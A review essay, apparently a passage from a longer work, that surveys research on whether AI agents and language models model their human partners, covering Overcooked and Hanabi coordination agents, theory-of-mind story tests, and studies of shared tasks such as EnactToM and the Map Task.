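Strouse and colleagues found that people in this game rarely move, so beating chance is easy. It would be fairer to compare the agent's accuracy with that of always predicting "stay". The agent also predicted people's movements more accurately in games with higher scores, which the researchers take to mean that skilled players are easier to predict. If so, the agent's predictions are least accurate for beginners, who may need its help most.

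The researchers looked for information about the partner's skill by training a probe to tell from the agent's memory whether the partner was an early, middle or late version. In the example they show, the probe did better than chance and became more accurate as the game went on. The same test on the 2025 agent, which had only played with itself, found no such pattern.

The researchers then applied these probes to games with people, who had rated their experience with Overcooked from 1 to 5 before playing. Those whom the probe classified as late-stage partners reported the most experience on average, but the classifications matched the ratings only loosely. Self-rated experience is a rough measure of skill, and the probe had learned only to distinguish programs at different stages of training, whose mistakes may be quite unlike a human beginner's. Still, the network seems to detect something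 about skill that is common to programs and people.

The agent also seems to use this information, at least with simulated partners. In one situation, it is holding an onion near two pots. The upper pot contains two onions and the nearer one contains one. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it prefers to walk to the upper pot and complete a soup itself. Across all five standard kitchens, the agent's choices depended on its partner's stage of training more than they would by chance.

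The researchers write that the network captures broad skill, not the fine-grained intent of a particular partner. It can roughly distinguish a beginner from an expert, but there is no sign that it can infer that a particular person is about to fetch a dish because they think the soup is ready. The study didn't test for beliefs.

### Blocking the usual route

Kang and colleagues found another way to produce varied partners. Their method, *state blocking*, penalises a training partner for coming close to a chosen situation, such as standing in a particular part of the kitchen. The partner still has to make soup, so it finds another way. Changing the blocked situation produces a partner with different habits. The program gradually learns to avoid blocking anything essential, such as picking up a dish, because the main agent learns little from a partner that can't do its job. The main agent trains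 partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself.

In Coordination Ring, the scores of agents trained this way fell only from 333 points to 316 with unfamiliar partners, while those of ordinary self-play agents fell from 287 to 41. In the human study, 40 people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of the five standard kitchens. State blocking had the highest average score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth teamwork.

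The state-blocking agent was compared with a broader set of agents than Cross-Environment Co-Play was, including GAMMA, E3T and a version of cross-environment training. But the cross-environment version seems to have trained on only five kitchens, which removes most of the variety that the method depends on. The state-blocking agent also trained in each test kitchen, with settings tuned for that kitchen. Nobody has compared the two 2026 methods directly. State blocking may well be better in a familiar kitchen, while Cross-Environment Co-Play is designed for new ones.

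The state-blocking agent also predicts its partner's next action, and Kang and colleagues tested how much this helps by removing one part of the method at a time. In Counter Circuit, the full method averaged 168 points in cross-play. This fell to 142 without the predictions and to 38 without the blocked partners. In this case, most of the improvement came from practising with varied partners, and predicting the partner's next move added comparatively little. The predictions are based on the current state of the kitchen, so they describe what a typical partner would do there more than what this partner tends to do.

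## Whether good teamwork shows a good model of the partner

An agent that cooks well with strangers may have learned something about its partners, or it may just have practised in so many situations that it can cope with whatever a stranger does. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these explanations and found that Overcooked agents fail with new partners mostly because they encounter situations they haven't practised.

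### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

The experiment changed only where practice games started. The researchers trained ten agents by self-play, had every pair play together, and saved every tenth state of the kitchen from those games. Each agent then resumed practising with a copy of itself, but started from one of the saved states, such as a kitchen where two unfamiliar partners had left plates in odd places. The researchers repeated this ten times without increasing the total amount of practice. No agent trained with a different agent, so no two could develop a shared convention.

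Average scores with unfamiliar agents rose from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit, from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination. The Forced Coordination score is close to the 200 points that the agents score with copies of themselves. In Coordination Ring, the agents still scored 71 points less than with copies of themselves, so conventions such as which way to walk round the counter may still matter there.

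Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is a poor test of coordination with strangers. All the partners were programs, so the result may not explain every failure with people. But it makes a high Overcooked score much weaker evidence that an agent understands its partner. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so neither has to work out what the other knows.

In the new version, OvercookedV2, each cook sees only the nearby squares. The game picks a recipe at random and shows it on a sign that may be visible to only one of the cooks, so the other has to find out what to make. There are three kinds of layout:

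- In **grounded coordination**, the cook who can see the sign can also press a button that reveals the recipe to the other, at a cost in points.
- In **test-time protocol formation**, there is no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play.
- In **demo cook**, they get neither, and one cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients that the other puts in the pot.

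Every method the researchers tried struggled with unfamiliar partners. In the simpler demo layout, self-play agents averaged 172 points with copies of themselves and 36 with other agents. Starting from varied states raised the score with other agents to 112, so unfamiliar situations were still a large part of the problem. In the simpler layout without a button, where wrong dishes cost points, self-play agents fell from 145 with copies of themselves to −81 with other agents. Fictitious co-play did best there, averaging just 6.

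In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) improved on earlier methods in the same demo layout by showing each agent what its partner's network was attending to. This is easy between programs, but an AI working with a person would have to estimate the person's attention from something like eye movements.

### Hanabi and the human proxies

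Players need this kind of inference in almost every game of Hanabi, a card game in which they can't see their own cards. They build five stacks, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight tokens to give a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Discarding a card recovers a token. The game ends the third time someone plays a card that doesn't fit. Hints are scarce and contain little information, so good players also consider why their partner chose a particular hint.

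An agent can get a nearly perfect score in the cooperative card game Hanabi without knowing anything about people. Ataraxos, the agent in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), averages 24.65 out of 25 points in the two-player game when it plays with itself. Good scores between separately trained agents can also be misleading evidence that they model their partners. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports a record score for such pairs in Hanabi, achieved by strongly rewarding randomness during training. In theory, enough of this reward makes every training run arrive at the same policy. The agents then work well together because they play alike, so they don't need to learn anything about each other.

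Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, test agents with more human-like partners. They collected 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, a website whose players learn a published set of conventions, and trained clones on them. The clones averaged about 19 points with copies of themselves, but they scored zero in 11% to 18% of games, because under the challenge's rules a third mistake wipes out the score. The researchers then let the clones practise by reinforcement learning, while penalising them for drifting away from human play:

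training loss = (1 − λ) × loss from the game + λ × distance from the clone's choices

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how closely the program has to stick to the clone. The two human proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points with copies of themselves and almost never scored zero. They played slightly less like humans than the clones did. Their first choice matched the person's actual move 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points lower than for the clones, but they gave hints about as often as people do. The researchers have not yet tested the proxies in games with real people, which they describe as the ultimate validation.

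Participants in the challenge receive only 1,858 of the two-player games to learn from. Their agent plays 1,000 games with the proxies. In an optional second test, the agent gives a probability for every possible move at each turn of human games it has never seen, and the test scores these probabilities by cross-entropy. The table shows some of the initial two-player results.

| Agent | Average score with the proxies | Cross-entropy on human moves |
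|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, without human data | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone of human play | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone of human play | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The clone was the best of these agents at matching human moves but the worst teammate, and more than half of its games ended with a score of zero. It had learned from few games, so it probably kept reaching positions it had never seen people handle. The clones trained on all 101,096 games did far better, so cloning can work with enough data.

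By contrast, the best response, an agent trained with a clone as its partner, was a good teammate but predicted people's moves badly. Its cross-entropy was 10.82, far worse than the 3.0 it would have got by giving all 20 possible moves the same probability. It typically gave the person's actual move a probability of about 1 in 50,000. More human data didn't remove the mismatch. A best response to a clone trained on the full dataset averaged 22.59 points, almost the same as the proxies, but its cross-entropy was still 5.00.

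These agents may still be able to predict people. The cross-entropy in this test measures how likely the agent itself would be to make the same move in the person's place, not what it expects its partner to do. A driving instructor who can predict a learner's mistakes would do badly on a test like this, because the instructor wouldn't make those mistakes. An agent that nearly always chooses the same move in a given position also scores badly when the person chooses a different one, even if that move is just as good. The table shows that an agent can work well with human-like partners without acting like a person, but it is only indirect evidence about the agent's model of people.

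### How off-belief learning treats its partner

*Off-belief learning* prevents the private codes that self-play produces by training an agent to interpret past moves as though a fixed policy had chosen them. At level 1, that policy picks moves at random, so when your partner points out a red card in your hand, you learn which of your cards are red and essentially nothing else. The agent still expects future moves to come from the policy it is learning, so it learns to give hints that are useful when taken literally.

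At level 2, the agent interprets past moves as though a level-1 player had made them. A level-1 player gives hints for a reason, so the agent can now infer that a red card is probably worth playing. Each higher level assumes that the partner is one level below it. The agent in the challenge was at level 4.

Off-belief learning therefore does involve a model of the partner, but the partner is an imaginary one that the training procedure fixes in advance. The model can be useful with people without accurately describing any of them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) points out one drawback, which is that if two players develop a new convention during a game, an off-belief agent will ignore it.

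*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much players get from hints beyond their literal meaning. For every card played, it calculates the probability that the card would fail if the player knew only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, then subtracts the actual failure rate. In games between people, cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal calculation predicted. For off-belief agents playing with copies of themselves, this gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, which looks close to the human gap.

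But people and level-5 agents don't use all the same conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) found the largest difference in the *finesse*, where a player points out one card to get the partner to play another. People sometimes played a card that no hint had touched, straight after a colour hint about another card. Going by the literal information alone, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. Level-5 agents almost never made such plays, yet they averaged 24.16 points, compared with 18.52 in the human games. An agent can therefore outscore people while missing something that its human partner may be trying to tell it. The people studied came from a community that teaches the finesse, so casual players may use it less.

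Fukushima and colleagues also applied their measure to older games between 228 people and three AI agents. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards with a literal failure probability of 38% to 41%. Their cards failed 34.4% of the time with an agent that gave informative hints without accounting for how the person would respond, but 14.4% of the time with the better of two agents that chose hints to prompt a particular action. The difference also appeared among people who had played with more than one kind of agent. It suggests that modelling a partner's response helps real people, and is better evidence of this than a team score, although two participants made more than half of the plays.

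### Language models and their copies

The challenge also tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 in 100 games per condition. It averaged 5.43 points with the two-player proxies, or 9.91 when its instructions described the human conventions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 14.2 for the same model and 15 to 18 for the best of its 17 models. These scores are not directly comparable with the challenge's, because most of the paper's teams consisted of copies of one model, and its teams kept their points after a third mistake.

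Hayler and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in a much simpler game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal, or she can switch a light on or off for free. The players have no agreed code for the light, so with a stranger Alice's best choice is to remove the wall, for a net gain of 5 points.

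As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean a cat, although it had noted in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary. Two copies of Gemini coordinated well, but when GPT-5.2 played Bob, it took the light to mean a dog. Gemini's success with a copy showed only that both copies made the same arbitrary assumption. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself, it nearly always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't use the light to identify the animal.

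The researchers then added instructions to avoid arbitrary conventions, and the models consistently removed the wall. This made them better partners, though the instructions contained no information about their particular partner. In a reduced version of Hanabi, most failures again came from assuming a convention that the partner didn't share. None of these games included people. Results for later models were mixed. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2.

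*LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng et al., 2025) compared game scores with a direct measure of understanding. Whenever a model gave a hint, it wrote down its reason, and the model that received the hint wrote down a guess at that reason. Another language model graded how well the two matched. Across 14 models, each playing in teams of five copies, those that interpreted hints better also tended to get higher game scores (r = 0.76). This could partly be because more capable models are better at both. The pattern also had large exceptions. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B scored 81.7 and 82.3 out of 100 on interpreting hints, but 7.2 and 22.9 out of 100 on the game.

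### The same agent at human speed

A team's results can also change when the AI's policy stays the same. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez paired people with a self-play agent in Overcooked. In the first study, 91 people played with the agent at its normal speed of one action per frame. In the second, 85 other people played with the same agent, slowed to match the pauses between human actions.

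The researchers divided the average score of the human-AI teams by the average score of pairs of people or pairs of AIs, whichever was higher. The ratio rose from 0.13 with the agent at normal speed to 0.75 with the agent slowed to human speed. Part of this increase came from a smaller denominator, because slowing the agent also removed the large advantage that pairs of AIs had at normal speed. In both studies, the human-AI teams still scored lower than pairs of people.

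People and the agent also divided the work differently. With the fast agent, people did more of every job. With the slowed agent, roles were clearer, and the AI concentrated on onions while people did more of the plating and delivering. Both agents had the same policy and therefore the same implicit model of people, if they had one at all, though an observer might have concluded that the slowed agent understood its partners better. The researchers note that the agent had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so people's slower pace was unfamiliar to it.

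### What a convincing test would include

A convincing test would need real people who differ in ways the AI can't learn before playing with them. In Hanabi, researchers could recruit some players who use the finesse and some who have never heard of it, and have the AI play several games with each person. Before each of the person's turns, the AI would record a probability for each move the person could make, separately from the move it would make in their place. The researchers would compare these predictions with those of a program based only on how people play on average, and separately score the turns where a finesse was possible.

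Hanabi is also well suited to testing whether an AI can recognize a person's false beliefs, because the AI can see the person's cards and the person can't. Researchers could pause some games, ask people what cards they think they are holding, and check whether the AI can predict their answers, including the wrong ones.

Accurate predictions would show that the AI has a model of the person, but not that the model improves its play. To test whether it does, researchers could secretly replace the AI's record of one person with its record of another, while keeping its policy, its speed and the order of the cards the same. If scores fell, especially when the two people had very different habits, the AI must have been using what it had learned about its partner. If scores stayed the same, the good teamwork had some other cause.

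## Theory-of-mind tests for language models

Testing whether a language model can infer people's beliefs takes much less effort than watching it play a game with somebody. The researcher describes a situation in a few sentences and asks what one of the people in it believes. Most of these stories come from child psychology, so researchers can give the same ones to children, adults and models and compare the scores. However, the people in the stories are invented, and a model can answer every question correctly without understanding any real person.

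### A false-belief story and its shortcuts

In one standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. The model then has to complete two sentences. One is about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and the answer is "popcorn". The other begins "She believes that the bag is full of", and the answer is "chocolate", because the label is her only information about the contents.

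A model that reports only the facts will answer "popcorn" both times and fail the test. But a model that repeats the word on the label will get the belief question right without considering what Sam knows. To detect this shortcut, the researcher has to change the story so that Sam's belief can't be inferred from the label. If Sam can't read, for example, the shortcut still gives "chocolate", but Sam has no reason to expect chocolate.

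The story of Sally's marble has a similar weakness. A model can get the right answer by naming the place where the object was first, without considering Sally at all.

### Kosinski's passes and Ullman's failures

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could solve such stories about as well as nine-year-old children. For the version published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories, so that models couldn't have memorised them (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski argued that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tests don't measure it even in people.

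Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, rejected that choice. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% in the original story, and nearly the same probability when small changes to the story made that answer wrong. The table also includes changes to a second story, in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

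| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
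| The cat sits *on* the containers, and John looks around | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

When the model had to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, it favoured popcorn in the version with the transparent bag, but a stray double space in the story changed its answer to chocolate.

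Ullman compares this to a machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody would give it 99% for multiplication, because the one failure suggests that it memorised the answers. In the same way, a few revealing failures on theory-of-mind tests should count for more than a high average score.

That argument assumes that people would pass the altered stories. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption as part of a larger comparison with 1,907 people. On ordinary false-belief stories, including new ones, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and the human participants all scored nearly perfectly. On alterations like Ullman's, the GPT models again did badly, but 757 people also failed on half of them. Some of these changes are therefore less trivial than they look, and failing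 them is weaker evidence that a model lacks something people have.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time to find where models went wrong. Often the models hadn't inferred that someone who sees a clear bag also recognises what is in it, so the failures may not come from an inability to reason about beliefs. Missing that inference would still be a serious fault in a teammate.

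Strachan and colleagues also found that one test rewarded models for assuming that characters were ignorant. In one story, Lisa tells Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no in every story of this type. GPT-4 scored below people, mostly because it answered that there wasn't enough information to tell. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was always right. Llama 2 scored above people, but follow-up tests suggested that it tended to assume ignorance regardless of the story. A fair test therefore also needs many stories in which the character does know.

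Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think people disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because they mean different things by "having" it. Those who report successes usually ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while critics ask whether it reaches them in the same way. For example, a robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it sees a red dot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal touches a mark on its own forehead, but this would not be evidence of self-recognition. For teamwork, I think it matters less whether a model reasons as people do than whether its answers stay accurate in new situations.

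### How newer models do

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude the classic tests, along with new stories they wrote based on seven of Ullman's changes. Grok-3-mini made the only mistake on the Sally and Ann stories. The models passed most of the altered stories, and Claude got full marks on five of the seven changes when it reasoned before answering.

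Claude scored zero on the other two, the transparent containers and the switch from "in" to "on". The other models also failed these, though GPT-5 got some partial credit. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it while Adu is at school. In its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower was in plain view. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models can't picture the scene. It also looks as if Claude recognised the type of story and gave the usual answer for that type. But the study didn't test people on the new stories, and they might make the same mistake.

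Newer tests also cover *higher-order beliefs*, or beliefs about beliefs, such as what Ann thinks Bob thinks. These matter in teamwork, for example when a nurse has to know whether the surgeon realises that a message has arrived. Results for older models conflict. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them at the sixth level of nesting, and another in which models got worse with each added level. In the tests by de Haan and colleagues, which went up to the fifth level, Claude made no mistakes when it reasoned before answering. The other models made mistakes only at the third level, and on the same questions, so those questions may just have been hard.

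High scores on familiar stories don't always carry over to unfamiliar ones. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B fell to slightly above chance on one balanced set of new questions. Another test, SimpleToM, leaves out clue words such as "thinks" and "believes", so the model has to notice for itself that someone is missing information (*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, 2026).

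### Predicting a partner without using the prediction

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most of these benchmarks are "broken" however well the test stories are written. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. We assume that a person who can predict a partner will use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues show that language models can fail to do so.

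The simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The table shows how often each player correctly predicted the partner's move, and how many fewer points per round it scored than perfect play would. Choosing at random would score 1 point per round less than perfect play, on average.

| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round |
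|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.07 |

Llama 2 nearly always predicted correctly that its partner would play "rock", but it still played about as well as a random player. Better predictions wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers gave the newer Llama 3 70B the partner's actual next move, it still lost 0.24 points per round, three times as many as the simple program lost.

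The high prediction scores are less impressive than they look because continuing a long sequence of "rock" is the kind of pattern completion that language models learn in training. When Mixtral had to answer a question about the next move instead, its accuracy fell to 59.6%. The gap between predicting and acting therefore depends partly on how researchers ask for the prediction.

By contrast, DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason before answering, played almost perfectly but predicted its partner badly. This supports the claim that a model can have one ability without the other, but also shows that a language model can adapt to a very simple partner. Against a partner that reacted to its moves, DeepSeek-R1 did far worse, losing 0.91 points per round, compared with 0.22 for the simple program.

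One of the replies Riemer and colleagues discuss is that literal theory of mind is enough when an AI only advises the person making the decisions. They accept this for some uses, but argue that people decide how much freedom to give an AI based on how reliably it acts. Another reply is that "broken" is too strong a word for tests that leave out one ability. That seems right for a researcher who only wants to know whether a model can follow a story, but "broken" is fair when a company uses story scores to decide whether an agent is ready to work with people.

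### A game of telling, asking and keeping quiet

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general inability to act on beliefs. The model plays a written game in which people enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. At the end, one player has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before that, the model can tell someone what is there or ask someone, either of which deducts half a point, or it can pass without losing any points.

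Suppose the model's teammate has to answer. If the teammate left before somebody swapped the objects, telling them earns the team 0.5 points overall and passing earns nothing. If the teammate already knows the answer, passing earns 1 point and telling them earns only 0.5. A model that always tells its teammate will be right only half the time, because the scenarios are balanced.

Ackerman tested 28 language models and ten people. When the models had to act without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent ones matched people at acting on what others knew or believed. With written reasoning, even older models did well at this, and the best were nearly perfect on every task. The ten people came from online groups for AI alignment researchers, so Ackerman uses their scores only to show that the scenarios are clear and that people can solve them.

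Some evidence also suggests that the models tracked beliefs instead of reacting to the wording. Adding irrelevant events to a scenario had little consistent effect on models that answered immediately, but adding more changes in what people knew made their answers worse.

The models that had to act without reasoning still could not reliably tell when their own information was out of date and they should ask their teammate. A colleague with this weakness would know when to correct you but could not be relied on to check with you when it needed to.

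### EnactToM

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 300 tasks set in a simulated 3D household, most of them involving three AI agents. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. In one task, only one agent knows which cabinet an object belongs in, and it has to tell its partners before they put the object somewhere else. In half of the tasks, agents also have private goals.

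Before accepting a task, the researchers let agents try it with all the private information revealed. They rejected tasks that the agents still failed, since those failures evidently weren't caused by a lack of knowledge about one another. At the end of each real attempt, the agents answered questions about what their partners knew. The table gives the average percentage of successful attempts for the standard and hard sets.

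| Model | Standard: task | Standard: belief questions | Hard: task | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

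No model completed any hard task in all three attempts, although the models averaged 45% on the belief questions. This headline result is less striking than it sounds, because a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would succeed three times in a row on only about one task in 8,000, if the attempts were independent. Judging from the percentages, the researchers scored only about 40 tasks per set.

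The gap between knowing and acting appears only in the hard set. In the standard set, the models averaged 19% on both measures, and both Gemini models did better on the tasks than on the questions. The program that wrote the hard tasks worked mainly from examples that leading models had failed, so low task scores are unsurprising. Completing a task is also harder than answering questions about it, because it takes a series of correct moves by several agents. The last three models in the table also had some unfinished runs, which counted as failures.

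The causes of failure are more informative than the scores. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In the cabinet task, by the time the agent with the crucial information sent it, its partners had used up their messages and put the object in the wrong place. In another task, an agent opened a fridge as required but never told the partners who needed to know. People could easily make such mistakes too, but the study compared the models only with one another.

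### Choosing the word a partner would choose

A *Schelling point*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people choose when they can't communicate, because each expects the other to choose it. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, use this idea to test whether a model can take account of what its partner doesn't know. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they pick the same word. In one game, the first player is a tailor, the second is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

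- If **both know** each other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If **only the tailor knows**, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon can't aim for a tailor's word, and the tailor should realise this.
- If **neither knows**, they should choose "bicycle", which doesn't depend on either profession.

Players choosing at random would both land on the expected word about 6% of the time. The researchers tested 14 models in 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded close to 100% of the time in the first two conditions. Most of the others found the expected word in fewer than half of the games when both players knew, and in only 20% to 30% when one did. They usually failed because the tailor didn't allow for the surgeon's ignorance. When neither player knew, nearly all the models failed unless they were instructed to think about what the other player knew, and even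 Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled.

This is a pilot study with only ten sets of words, and most of the models were small (1 to 31 billion parameters). Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word sets and graded the models' reasoning, which may have helped it. No people played, so it isn't clear that "bicycle" is the natural choice when neither player knows. Someone might reasonably pick "stitches" because it goes with two of the other words. Rocca and colleagues plan to test pairs of people next.

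### Beliefs inside the network

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal state, as they did for partners' speed in the kitchen agents. Hu and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Jamali and colleagues which found that language models' internal representations carried information about whether a belief in a story was true or false. The stories came from research that recorded single neurons in people. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) finds that a model uses the same internal slot for what is true and what a character believes, and keeps the two apart by controlling which information reaches the slot. The model also reuses this slot for beliefs about beliefs.

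If so, a probe that finds "box" in the slot can't by itself show whether the model is representing where the marble is or where Sally thinks it is. It also can't show that the model uses this information. Researchers could test that by changing the information and seeing whether the answer changes to match. The same test applies to what a model may have inferred about its user, such as their age or expertise. If a probe can read "beginner" from the network, but changing this to "expert" leaves the explanations just as basic, the model is not relying on it.

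A record is easier to change when it is kept outside the network. Sclar and colleagues (2023) had a program keep an explicit record of each character's beliefs while a language model answered questions, and the model's scores rose.

### From a character to a colleague

Story-based tests give a model the evidence that an AI at work would have to collect for itself, such as the fact that a nurse was out of the room when a patient's dose changed. A perfect score shows that the model can draw the right conclusion once somebody has picked out the relevant facts.

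The characters in theory-of-mind test stories are unusually predictable because they believe whatever they last saw or heard, and whoever wrote the story decides the right answer. A real nurse may have forgotten a patient's old dose, guessed the new one or heard about it in the corridor. The only way to find out is to ask, and researchers have begun to do this in tests on shared work.

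## How well language models read people during shared work

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, had people record what they were thinking at each step of a shared task, then tested whether language models could predict those thoughts. They used the Map Task, a classic exercise for studying how pairs communicate. The guide has a map with a route on it. The follower has a map without the route and with one landmark in a different place. They message each other in a chat window while the follower tries to draw the route. In 13 of the 25 pairs, the guide could also watch the follower draw.

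When the follower had drawn a quarter, half and three quarters of the route, both people briefly said aloud what they thought was going on. After the session, they went back through their own actions, with screenshots and their earlier remarks to jog their memory. For every message or change to the drawing, they chose a label for each of three things:

- the team's goal, such as "Working toward a shared understanding"
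- their partner's state of mind, such as "Understood the situation; on the same page"
- their own reasoning, such as "Repairing a mistake or misunderstanding"

The 50 participants labelled 2,987 actions. People can revise their reasons in hindsight, so the researchers compared participants' later explanations with what they had said during the task. On a text similarity measure with a maximum of 1, people's remarks during the task scored 0.43 against their own later explanations and 0.33 against other people's. The explanations evidently preserve some of what each person thought at the time, but this is a fairly weak check.

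Chen and colleagues call the label for the partner "perceived partner intent", which is a little misleading because the options describe whether the partner seemed to understand, not what the partner was about to do. A model that predicts the label correctly has learned to predict whether the follower thinks the guide understands, and the follower may be wrong. Pairs felt aligned more often when the guide could see the drawing, but their routes were no more accurate. On average, 65% of the squares they drew were on the correct route, compared with 67% for the other pairs.

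### Scores for followers and guides

The researchers used four general-purpose models without extra training (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-35B) and two smaller Qwen3 models that they trained on 19 of the sessions. They tested all six models on the other six sessions. Newer models exist, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which appears in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), so the scores may understate what current models can do.

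For each action, the model received the action, the person's profile, the map, the session history and the labels the person had chosen for earlier actions. The table shows the range of accuracy for the four general-purpose models and how often people in the test sessions chose the most common label.

| What the model had to predict | Commonest label | Accuracy for followers | Accuracy for guides |
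|---|---|---|---|
| The team's goal | 57% | 64–75% | 35–56% |
| Perceived partner intent | 65% | 67–76% | 34–58% |
| The person's own reasoning | 42% | 52–60% | 23–32% |

The models' scores for followers were only slightly above the base rate when the guide could see the drawing. They scored 73% to 76%, while "on the same page" made up 71% of the partner labels. When the guide couldn't see the drawing, the models beat the base rate by more, scoring 67% to 72% against 60%.

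None of the four models reached the base rate for guides on any of the three questions. This comparison is rough because the published base rates combine guides and followers, and guides may have chosen the most common labels less often. Still, the results are not good evidence that these models can tell what a guide is thinking. Chen and colleagues suggest that guides do a lot of planning and monitoring that never appears in the chat, whereas followers mostly respond to instructions that the model can read.

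The earlier labels make the test easier too. Someone who has chosen "on the same page" for the last ten actions will probably choose it again, so a program could do well by copying the previous answer. The results don't include such a program for comparison. An AI at work wouldn't normally have a list of its colleague's past thoughts.

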